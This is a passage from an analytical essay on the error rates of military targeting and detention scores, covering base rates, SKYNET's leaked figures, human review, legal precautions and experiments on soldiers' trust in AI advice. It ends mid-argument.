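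Pollanen was writing about American courts, where risk scores for violence have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. The commercial score COMPAS had a ratio of 4.3 in records from Broward County, Florida. In those records, 17 per cent of all defendants were later arrested for violence, compared with 47 per cent of those COMPAS flagged. If the base rate were 2 per cent instead of 17, the same flag would be right 8 per cent of the time.

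A wartime score that estimates whether someone belongs to an armed group could do much better than a court score, because membership already exists and can leave traces in phone records, whereas a court score has to predict an act that most defendants never commit. But the same arithmetic applies to any method of picking people out, including an informer's word.

### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

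In the region of one million adults, the phrase could describe very different lists.

| What the 90 per cent refers to | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all adults classified correctly | At least 80,000 | At most 17% |
| Share of fighters flagged, and share of civilians left alone | 98,000 | 16% |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | About 1,800, if the software detects 80% of fighters | 90% |

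Suppose 20,000 of a population's one million adults are fighters. A program that classifies 90 per cent of the adults correctly makes 100,000 mistakes. At most 20,000 of these can be missed fighters, so at least 80,000 are civilians wrongly flagged as fighters. A program that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent of the adults correctly but would find no fighters.

*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar comparison for software that predicts crime in London. If the software had 90 per cent accuracy, it would misclassify 960,000 people. If it had 90 per cent precision and detected 90 per cent of offenders, it would wrongly flag between 9,600 and 19,200. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the European Union's automated screening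 of air passengers for terrorists and serious criminals would produce 500,000 false positives a year, even with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

The 90 per cent reported for Lavender was its precision, the share of flagged people who were members, so about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. If about 2 per cent of the people rated were members, the software must have been about 440 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. Good phone data might make that possible, but a broad definition of a member would also have raised the figure.

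### Lowering the threshold

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one halves the number of missed fighters but multiplies the number of wrongly flagged civilians by ten. Of the 90,200 names it adds, 2,000 (2.2 per cent) belong to fighters, which is hardly better than picking adults at random. The loose list's overall precision is higher, at 16 per cent, only because it also includes the names from the strict list, a larger share of which belong to fighters.

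If people with higher scores are more likely to be fighters, extending the list down the ranking adds people who are less likely to be fighters than those already on it. Officers who must produce more names without new intelligence have to take them from lower in the ranking, so the share of mistakes rises. Even if the software ranked everyone perfectly, a list of 37,000 people in a region with 20,000 fighters would contain 17,000 wrong names.

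If the army detained everyone on the strict list, only 4,000 fighters would remain among some 974,000 adults, a base rate of 0.4 per cent. Unless the group recruited replacements, a second list of the same length would then contain a much larger share of errors.

Lowering a threshold can sharply increase false positives. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines software that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is practically zero, but the software accepts any 15, so it would flag about 226 in every million innocent people. On the same assumptions, a threshold of 12 would flag about 5,450. The example does not include how many real targets the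 software would find, so readers cannot weigh the false alerts against correct ones.

Pollanen proves in the paper on courts that any rescaling of the scores that keeps people in the same order leaves the trade-off between missed fighters and wrongly flagged civilians unchanged. Rescaling can still bring the number on the screen closer to the true probability. An officer who sees "16 per cent likely to be a fighter" has better information than one who sees "high risk".

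### Why the measured error may itself be wrong

All these calculations assume that someone knows who the fighters are. In a real test, people decide this from intelligence files, which may contain the same errors as the score. Suppose checkers confirm every fighter on a list but also wrongly confirm half of the civilians as fighters, because they find the phone records that produced the flag convincing. If they report a precision of 90 per cent, the true figure is 80 per cent. A list of 37,000 would then hold 7,400 wrong names, not the 3,700 implied by the reported figure.

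The test group may also contain a different proportion of fighters from the population. If the army tried the loose threshold on 100 fighters and 100 civilians, the software would flag 90 fighters and 10 civilians, a precision of 90 per cent. At the same threshold, its precision across the whole region is 16 per cent. A statistics lecture from Carnegie Mellon University warns against expecting error rates from artificially balanced data to hold elsewhere.

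A system can also become less accurate when physical conditions change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that worked well in perfect conditions and failed badly after a subtle change. According to Military Times, it was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence values were 90 per cent. That program recognised objects, but a score for people can fail in the same way when the army uses it in another district.

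A single error rate can also hide differences between groups. In a numerical example, Pollanen compares a lightly policed group and a heavily policed one, in each of which 3 per cent of people are dangerous. A harmless person has a 15 per cent chance of having each of ten risk markers in the first group and a 35 per cent chance in the second, because police record more about people there. Of the people the same score flags, 64 per cent are dangerous in the lightly policed group and 11 per cent in the heavily policed one. A similar difference could arise in a war, because people who live where an armed group runs the clinics and offices will phone its members more often, whatever they think of the group.

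Behaviour also changes. People give away phones and leave armed groups, and fighters have good reason to drop any habit they think the software looks for. Civilians change their habits too. In the invented town, moving house counted as a sign of membership. If bombing displaced most of the residents, nearly everyone would gain that point, and a false positive rate measured before the bombing would be far too low.

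Developers usually test a model by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data during training and checking the model's answers on that part. Because the hidden cases come from the same files, this test cannot show whether the files are wrong or out of date. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), from Australia's defence research agency DST Group, makes the same point about models in general and recommends checking data quality and involving a wider group of reviewers.

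Researchers can also get the procedure wrong. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* re-examined four papers on predicting civil war and concluded that the main findings of all four were invalid, because information about the answers had leaked into the models. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. In another, they had given the model stand-ins for the outcome it was supposed to predict.

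The best correction would be to find out who the flagged people actually were, but armies often don't. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites records in which American officials classed the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". Suppose strikes on 100 flagged people killed 20 confirmed fighters, 5 confirmed civilians and 75 people whom nobody identified. The list's precision could be anywhere from 20 to 95 per cent, depending on how many of the 75 were fighters. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing civilian harm, which will make such gaps harder to fill.

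It is also impossible to observe what detained people would have done if released, so the true base rate may be higher than the rate among people who were released. Pollanen replies that this would not change the conclusion for American courts. Doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 per cent would lower the likelihood ratio needed for a precision of 50 per cent from 32 to 16, which is still well above what the courts' tools achieve. The reply is less convincing for an army that holds people it captured in combat, because those detainees might be many times more dangerous than the people it released.

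### SKYNET's published error rates

Error rates are public for at least one wartime score because Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked slides about it. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes how the agency's analysts tried to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They used records of calls and movements, not the content of conversations.

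The analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers. They trained the software to distinguish six of them from 100,000 phones chosen at random, then checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this with each of the seven phones left out in turn, and assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people. The table shows the false positive rate at the threshold where the software missed half of the couriers, and how many phones it would wrongly flag at that rate among 55 million.

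| Method | False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged in 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier, using all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Machine learning from the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Machine learning with extra phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Because couriers are very rare, most of the people flagged would not be couriers, even at a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the software would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other people, so about 10 per cent of those flagged would be couriers. If there were only 100 couriers, the share would be about 1 per cent.

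In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) calculated from the 0.18 per cent rate that the program may have wrongly labelled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. The threshold would have produced that many errors, but the slides show no sign that anyone compiled a list of everyone above it. The analysts looked at the 500 highest scores.

The test was weak. It included only seven couriers' phones, so a single extra success or failure would change the detection rate by 14 percentage points. The data scientist Patrick Ball criticised the agency's use of machine learning, and the Carnegie Mellon University lecture lists SKYNET as a failure to cross-validate properly but leaves students to work out the flaw. One likely flaw is that the analysts tested the software on the same innocent phones they used to train it, since they describe leaving out each courier in turn but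 do not mention leaving out any innocent phones. If they did use the same 100,000 phones for both, the software would have made mistakes at a higher rate on the millions of phones outside its training data.

The labels were also doubtful. To get the extra phones, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The software's model of a courier was therefore based partly on what analysts already believed about couriers.

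When they ran the improved version on all 55 million phones, 21 of the top 500 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They took this as a sign they were "on the right track". It is fair evidence that the score could find people who interested the agency, so it might help an analyst decide where to look next. But being under surveillance does not make someone a courier, and there was no such evidence for the other 479.

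In the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide names him as a member of al-Qaeda. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, reported that Zaidan "absolutely" denied this and that he already had a number on a terrorism watch list. If he was listed wrongly, a test that relied on the watch list would have counted flagging him as a success. Hosni and Vulpiani note that Zaidan was certainly "linked" to al-Qaeda, because he covered it as a journalist, and that software probably could not distinguish covering the group from taking part in it.

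Whether SKYNET ever guided a strike is unknown. The Intercept connected it with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. Just Security thinks it unlikely that officials chose targets from the program alone, and more likely that they used it as one source among several. A second set of slides, summarised on the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) page *SKYNET* (2015), lists "analytic triage" after the automated stage, which suggests that people sorted the results. Zaidan later sued the US government, believing he was on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he offered only speculation to connect SKYNET with such a list.

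### What a reviewer can remove

Human review reduces the number of false positives only if the reviewer can detect the mistakes behind them. Suppose the 16,000 fighters on the earlier strict list are all men, and the 9,800 civilians on it include 1,800 women and 3,000 men who each use a phone that once belonged to a fighter.

| What the reviewer checks | Fighters left | Civilians left | Precision |
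|---|---|---|---|
| The phone records behind the score | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
| Whether the person is a man | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% |
| Whether the phone has changed hands | 16,000 | 6,800 | 70% |
| Separate evidence of membership | 14,400 | 980 | 94% |

A reviewer who rereads the same phone records will find the same pattern and remove nobody from the list. Checking each person's sex removes the women but leaves every wrongly flagged man. Checking who has the phone removes people flagged for someone else's calls, but not a police officer or a relative flagged for calls they really made.

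The last row shows the result if the reviewer has evidence from another source, such as a witness who knows the person, and that evidence clears 90 per cent of the civilians but wrongly clears 10 per cent of the fighters. The evidence helps so much because its errors are independent of the score's. It would add much less if the witness had accused someone only after hearing that the army was tracking that person's phone.

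European law requires a person to examine every automated match of an air passenger before police act on it. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by a network of digital-rights groups, reports that five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis had been wrongly identified, according to figures the court cited. Wernick and colleagues add that the court never defined a true positive, and that some innocent passengers may still be flagged after the human check.

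A good check also cannot fully make up for a low threshold. If reviewers applied the same separate evidence to the loose list, they would have to examine 116,000 people instead of 25,800. They would leave 16,200 fighters and 9,800 civilians on the list, a precision of 62 per cent, the same as the strict list before review.

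## Does a score answer the question the law puts to the decision-maker?

A membership score estimates how closely a person resembles known members of an armed group. A commander considering an attack, however, has to decide whether the law allows forces to attack this person now, given any doubt about who he is, the checks they could still make and the civilians they expect to harm. An official considering detention has to decide whether the threat from this person makes it necessary to hold him. A score can help with parts of both decisions, but even a perfectly accurate one would not settle the rest.

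### A policeman on a fighters' street

Suppose a policeman called Sami lives in the invented town. He directs traffic and investigates thefts. He shares a phone with his brother, who fights for the armed group, and several other fighters live on their street. Last month the brother used the phone to call another member, which gives Sami 3 points. The brother also keeps changing its SIM card, which adds 1 point. With 4 points, Sami is on the list of flagged people. Of the 48 or so residents with exactly 4 points, 15 are members, so his chance of being one is about 31 per cent.

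| Fact about Sami | Effect on his score | Bearing on an attack | Bearing on detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a policeman | None, unless the model uses occupation | Police are normally civilians | The job alone does not make him a threat |
| His brother made the call and changed the SIM cards | Adds all 4 points | Sami may have no part in the fighting | He might still pass on messages |
| His brother has since left town with the phone | None until the army updates its data | Forces may attack only someone who is a lawful target at that moment | The threat may have gone |
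| His children sleep in the next room | None | The commander must take the expected harm to them into account | Little |

### Whether forces may attack him

Forces may attack a police officer if the other side has made the police part of its armed forces, or while the officer takes a direct part in the fighting. Who counts as a member of an armed group is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that only people with a continuous combat role are members of the group's fighting forces, so a recruiter or an accountant remains a civilian. The United States takes a broader view. A model cannot settle this, because it learns the definition used by the people who labelled its training files. If they counted everyone on the group's payroll as a member, the model could correctly predict that Sami would be labelled a member, even though the law still protected him from attack.

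Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the facts that make someone a lawful target from the signs by which forces recognise such people. Carrying ammunition for an armed group could itself make a person a lawful target. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's army, and his uniform is only a sign of that, though usually a reliable one. Sami's phone records are a much weaker sign. But Wolf does not think this rules scores out, since several weak signs can together be strong evidence.

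Suppose a better model puts Sami's chance of being a fighter at 90 per cent. Among 100 people with the same records, 90 are fighters, and nothing in those records shows whether Sami is one of the other ten. An informer's report is also only probably right, so the law cannot demand certainty, but it does demand an effort to find out more. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law. A neighbour might be able to say which brother carries the phone, which would be evidence about Sami himself rather than about people with similar records.

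The army must also find the man it has flagged. Soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform classify and locate him at the same time, but Wolf notes that a system like Lavender splits this into two steps, either of which can go wrong. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right only 81 per cent of the time. Emelie Andersin points out in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that facial recognition can establish who a man is, but not whether he is a civilian or is too badly wounded to fight.

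Sami's score is the same whether he is alone on a road or at home with his children. But proportionality depends on who is with him and on what the army gains by killing him. If Sami only directs traffic, killing him brings no military advantage, so a mistake about his role also makes the proportionality assessment wrong. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) adds that the law requires armies to anticipate foreseeable indirect and cumulative harm, such as the effects of damage to civilian infrastructure.

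Other software could help estimate where civilians are. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how phone locations, social media and reports from aid workers could improve these estimates, although staff can rarely process such material by hand in time. But a good estimate that a strike would kill three children does not settle whether three deaths are excessive. There is no formula for that, and lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information.

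### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 of the Protocol requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said it read the rule as covering only substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. At 31 per cent, Sami is probably a civilian, and no serious reading of the rule would permit an attack. At 90 per cent, lawyers could disagree, and much would depend on whether there was time to learn more. An analyst considering a man asleep at home usually has that time, while a soldier under fire may have only seconds.

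Wolf interprets "feasible" as a balance between the civilian lives a check would save and its military drawbacks, such as delay or missed targets. If 20 in every 100 flagged people are civilians, a check that halves the errors spares ten of them. If only one in 100 is a civilian, the same check spares one civilian for every 200 people flagged, and an army could more easily argue that it was not worth the delay. The army therefore has to measure its error rate before it can know which checks the law requires. Wolf also thinks that using a score with an extremely high error rate could amount to an indiscriminate attack if nobody corrects the errors, but gives no figure for "extremely high".

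The length of the list affects this calculation. If one analyst needs an hour to find out who carries a phone, checking the town's 59 names would take less than two working weeks, while checking the 37,000 names reported for Lavender would take more than 18 years. If an army chose the threshold that made its list so long, it has a poor excuse for saying that the check was not feasible. The law does not oblige it to attack everyone on the list, so it could check fewer people properly and leave the rest alone.

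### Whether officials may detain him

Suppose foreign soldiers occupy the town and arrest Sami. The Fourth Geneva Convention's test for interning a civilian in occupied territory, "imperative reasons of security", concerns the future, so a prediction can count towards internment in a way that it cannot for an attack. Good evidence that Sami would join his brother's unit next month might give the forces grounds to intern him, but they could not lawfully attack him today, because he is still a civilian taking no part in the fighting. By contrast, the enemy may attack a soldier asleep in his barracks, however little danger he poses in person.

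Even when a person poses a threat, detention must also be necessary. The Convention provides a milder measure, assigned residence, which means ordering someone to live in a particular place. Bridgeman describes review boards in conflicts with armed groups that considered whether anything short of continued detention could deal with the threat. A score built from the records of released detainees would not show whether a milder measure would be enough. Suppose that ten of every 100 people like Sami helped the fighters after release, mostly by passing on messages from a shared phone. Taking away the phone might prevent most of that help, but the army would know this only if it had tried it with similar people.

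At periodic review, the town's score also cannot show the board what Sami would do if it released him, whether or not officials recalculate it. The score depends partly on whether someone phoned a known member in the past month. If officials recalculate it after six months in detention, Sami loses 3 points because he has had no phone, and he loses the last point once he has gone a full year without a new SIM card. If they do not recalculate it, he keeps all 4 points even if his brother has died or left the country.

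Bridgeman does not rule out using algorithms as one part of the decision, but she is concerned that officials who defer too much to a model that is often wrong could breach the state's duty to detain only when necessary. In Sami's case, the score would be a reason to ask about the phone, and the answer would be far better evidence than the score.

### The case for using scores anyway

People also judge badly. One analyst may assume that every man on Sami's street is a fighter, while another clears Sami because policemen seem respectable. An officer grieving for a friend may be too quick to see people as enemies, and B. preferred Lavender to a soldier's judgement for this reason. A points table would at least treat two men with the same records alike. At Guantánamo, analysts gave higher risk ratings to detainees who made threats in custody, and nobody has published evidence that those men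 were more dangerous after release.

Scores are also easier to test than verbal judgements. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains why one bad outcome reveals little about the quality of a judgement. If a general gives his army a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and it loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky. It takes many such predictions to see whether about 70 per cent of them come true. Software stores a number for every person, so its scores can be checked this way, whereas an intelligence officer who writes "probably a member" leaves no number to check. But the scores cannot be tested if the army never finds out who the flagged people really were.

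Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why using software must lead to more false identifications. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons on legal grounds that could also apply to scores. It argues that critics who say these weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants misunderstand the rule, which forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacks that are indiscriminate in nature. On that view, a method is not unlawful just because it makes some mistakes. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, adds that AI tools can help a commander use more sources of information in real time.

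Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* objects that these hopes are hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. Those reports are strong evidence that an army can use a score badly, but they do not show what the same officers would have done without one.

A good classifier could improve distinction if the army attacked no more people than before. Suppose analysts working alone name 100 people, of whom 70 are fighters, and with a score they name 100, of whom 85 are fighters. The number of civilians on the list falls from 30 to 15. But if the score lets them name 300 people with the same accuracy, the list will contain 45 civilians, even though each person on it is more likely to be a fighter than when the analysts worked alone.

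### Cheaper predictions and costlier judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay are more optimistic about the people who work with such software. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, including facts about the present, and "judgement" to mean deciding what outcomes are worth. Machine learning makes predictions cheaper, and when a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. They therefore expect human judgement to become more valuable.

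In the town, the software predicts that Sami has a 31 per cent chance of being a member. Someone still has to decide how bad it would be to detain or kill an innocent policeman compared with missing a fighter. If commanders can define in advance exactly when forces should act, they can make that judgement once, set a threshold and apply it to thousands of people. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this works best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They give targeting error as an example of the risk when the goal is clear but the data are sparse. Where cases differ in ways nobody foresaw, even junior soldiers have to judge each one and be able to tell whether the data behind a prediction are reliable.

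This argument has limits when the reviewer has no independent information. Suppose a lieutenant has only a score of 4 points and a recording of a man's voice. He can reject everyone with 4 points because the risk is too high, but even with good judgement and great concern for civilians, he lacks the data to tell Sami from the 15 real members with the same score. His judgement would be more valuable if he could ask who carries the phone, but the economics does not guarantee that the army will give him the time or the means to do so.

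Goldfarb and Lindsay's own work allows for this objection. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), warns that good data and clear judgement may both be missing in war. They also expect responsibility to blur as more people take part in a decision. In Sami's case, the data team might say it only produced a score, and the lieutenant might say he only checked a voice, while the commander trusted them both.

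Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that software can narrow a decision before the commander sees it, by showing one target and leaving out the alternatives. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, where the person can at least see the alternatives. If the screen shows only Sami's score, the lieutenant may not think to consider whether Sami's brother made the calls.

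In a training exercise Talbert took part in, software monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a man who left by a side door, simply disguised and with his head lowered. The software had moved that camera's video down its list and others up. When data from another sensor suggested the man had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. Human judgement corrected the software, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect, but only because the analyst had the other sensor's data and access to the original video.

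### Dorsey and Bo on the targeting cycle

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the lawyers Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute argue that decision-support systems need legal scrutiny even though a person makes the final decision. They describe how armies carry out their duty to take precautions during the phases of the targeting cycle, then examine the systems that Israel has reportedly used since October 2023. They argue that these systems increasingly identify, select and nominate targets. Those tasks come before the commander's approval, so software can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally.

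Sami's case shows why the order matters. Analysts can best check who carries his phone in phase 2, when they develop targets and may have hours or days. If they skip the check, the commander in phase 4 receives a target nominated as a fighter and considers how many bystanders a strike would kill. The crew in phase 5 then confirms that the man at the address is Sami. The commander and crew may both do their tasks correctly and still kill a policeman whom nobody had shown to be a fighter.

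Dorsey and Bo write that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight and accountability. These factors can reinforce one another. For example, a reviewer with 20 seconds has no time to discover an error and more reason to trust the machine. Dorsey and Bo conclude that regulators, armies and engineers should focus less on autonomous weapons and also address the risks of decision-support systems.

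The Israeli military describes its procedures differently. According to *JUSTICE*, they confine AI to the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and later phases include corroboration and a review by legal advisers. If officers follow these procedures, they have several chances to clear Sami. But a wrong assumption can do the most damage in an early phase, because later reviewers may treat it as established. The procedures protect him only if someone in a later phase looks for new evidence about his role.

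Dorsey and Bo's three factors are not equally well supported. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal scholars often assume automation bias without evidence that it affects targeting. The argument about speed does not depend on that assumption, because even an officer who distrusts the software cannot investigate a man in 20 seconds. Wolf objects that the legal debate has concentrated too much on the person at the screen. An army can also protect civilians by choosing better features or raising the threshold, and these measures work no matter how tired or trusting the reviewer is.

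### When every target is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli legal scholars, think that a target list could do great harm even if the army solved all these problems and every person listed was a fighter. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but generally requires none. Soldiers sometimes spare a lawful target out of compassion, for political reasons or because they lack the means to attack. In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, a blog post from June 2025, Shany and Shereshevsky call the total harm that the law allows a "ceiling" and the harm that armies actually do a "floor". They regard the gap as essential to making war more humane.

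Shany and Shereshevsky first used this idea against autonomous weapons, in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). They object to such weapons even if the weapons obey the rules better than people do, because a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would turn the law's permission to attack into an instruction. In the blog post, they said that this objection generally does not extend to decision-support systems, since an officer can still decline to attack.

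In another joint article, which Shereshevsky summarises in the 2026 essay, they argue that decision-support systems also threaten restraint by removing a practical limit. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. If officers decline one lawful target in five, they attack 80 people a year in the first case and 14,600 in the second. The officers are equally merciful in each decision, but to keep the number of attacks at 80 when using the system, they would have to decline more than 99 per cent of the targets.

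As one remedy, Shany and Shereshevsky consider a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Suppose Sami's brother, a junior fighter, is at home with four civilian relatives. At present, a commander has to judge whether the relatives' deaths would be excessive. With a threshold of two civilian deaths, the law would presume the strike unlawful.

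Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to agree on who counts as a high-value target, and that the rule could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Another difficulty is that if Maven supports almost all American strikes, as reported for the war on Iran, the rule would cover nearly everything the United States attacks. Applying the threshold would also depend on an estimate of how many people are in a building, which may come from software with its own errors. Officers could start to treat any number below the threshold as permitted. Two of Abraham's sources described a fixed allowance of this kind for strikes on junior members in Gaza.

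Shereshevsky presents the argument about restraint as theory. It remains an open question whether, in a dense city and between enemies who hate each other, an army without such software would cause much less destruction or would attack as widely as its staff could manage. The testimony from Gaza is mixed. B. described pressure for more names, which suggests that the length of the list sometimes limited the bombing. E.'s remark about saving munitions suggests that at other times the limit was the supply of bombs. Armies short of precise information have also been able to use more destructive methods instead of holding back. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that industrial-age forces made up for inaccurate weapons by bombing whole areas.

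## Do soldiers follow AI recommendations or distrust them?

An officer's decision to spare someone on a target list depends partly on how much the officer trusts the list. In the few experiments that have put military personnel in this position, they trusted software less than many of its critics expected. Civilians in a similar experiment mostly deferred to a machine whose advice was random.

These results are easy to misread, because people who prefer human advice may still follow bad advice from software. Suppose an officer approves 60 of 100 strikes when a human analyst recommends them, and 50 of the same 100 when software does. The officer prefers the analyst's advice, but if only 30 of the strikes were justified, the officer still approved at least 20 unjustified ones on the software's recommendation. To detect automation bias, researchers have to give people wrong advice and see whether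 they follow it, while detecting algorithm aversion requires seeing whether they reject correct advice.

### A disaster of each kind

Both too much and too little trust in military computer systems have led to deaths. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation suggests another explanation. The ship's recorded data showed that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. They may have misread the data without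 deciding to distrust it.

The usual example of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. British investigators noted that the army's training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

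### Fewer approvals for software

The largest experiments on soldiers and targeting software come from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page, describes the basic comparison, in which participants judge target intelligence that comes from AI in some cases and from human analysts in others.

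Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human analysts, especially, according to Shereshevsky, when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm. The preference for human analysts shrank in the second experiment, where the researchers also showed participants some of the data behind each recommendation. A commenter at Schneier on Security counted three pieces of source data per strike. The three researchers claim only a reduction in their abstract, while Shereshevsky writes elsewhere that the gap disappeared. Both statements can be true if the remaining gap was too small to detect.

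Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a wrong recommendation, so the experiments appear to have measured how willing participants were to approve a strike. They cannot show whether participants would have noticed a wrong recommendation. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, which means that participants did not favour software over human analysts. They may still have approved too many strikes, whichever source recommended them.

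Approving fewer strikes when the advice comes from software rather than analysts isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who has never seen proof of a program's accuracy has good reason to hesitate before approving a strike that may kill many civilians. The researchers could call this hesitation "algorithm aversion" in the strict sense only if they showed that the software's advice was at least as good as the analysts'.

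The effect of showing the source data is also hard to judge without testing wrong recommendations. The researchers say that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, and some participants may well have used the data to look for weaknesses. But accurate data can make a false conclusion more convincing. An explanation in the case of Sami, the policeman who shares a phone with his brother, would list a call to a known member and several changes of SIM card. Both are real, so an officer who reads the list may become more willing to approve a strike on the wrong man. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow encouraged misplaced trust.

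### Who notices wrong advice?

Kahn and colleagues tested how people respond to wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were at most 25 years old and had attended university, so they resembled the cadets in age and education.

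Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each classified ten aircraft under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from a source described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the five easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to show whether the advice was right.

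| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row understates how often wrong advice misled both groups, because in roughly half of the rounds it includes, the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. The third row excludes those rounds and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. Its rates still include some people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no answer to switch, which means the rates must have been higher among people whose answers the wrong advice contradicted.

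The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, and the margins of error for the adjusted rates don't overlap. The reason is less certain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The adjustment for practice scores should account for part of this difference in skill, though five practice rounds are a crude measure. Another possible reason is that public experience of AI changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025.

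The cadets may not represent other soldiers, either. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### The doubtful figure for aversion

The last row of the table seems to show that both groups rejected correct AI advice in almost half of all cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not protect them from aversion. The figure probably doesn't support this.

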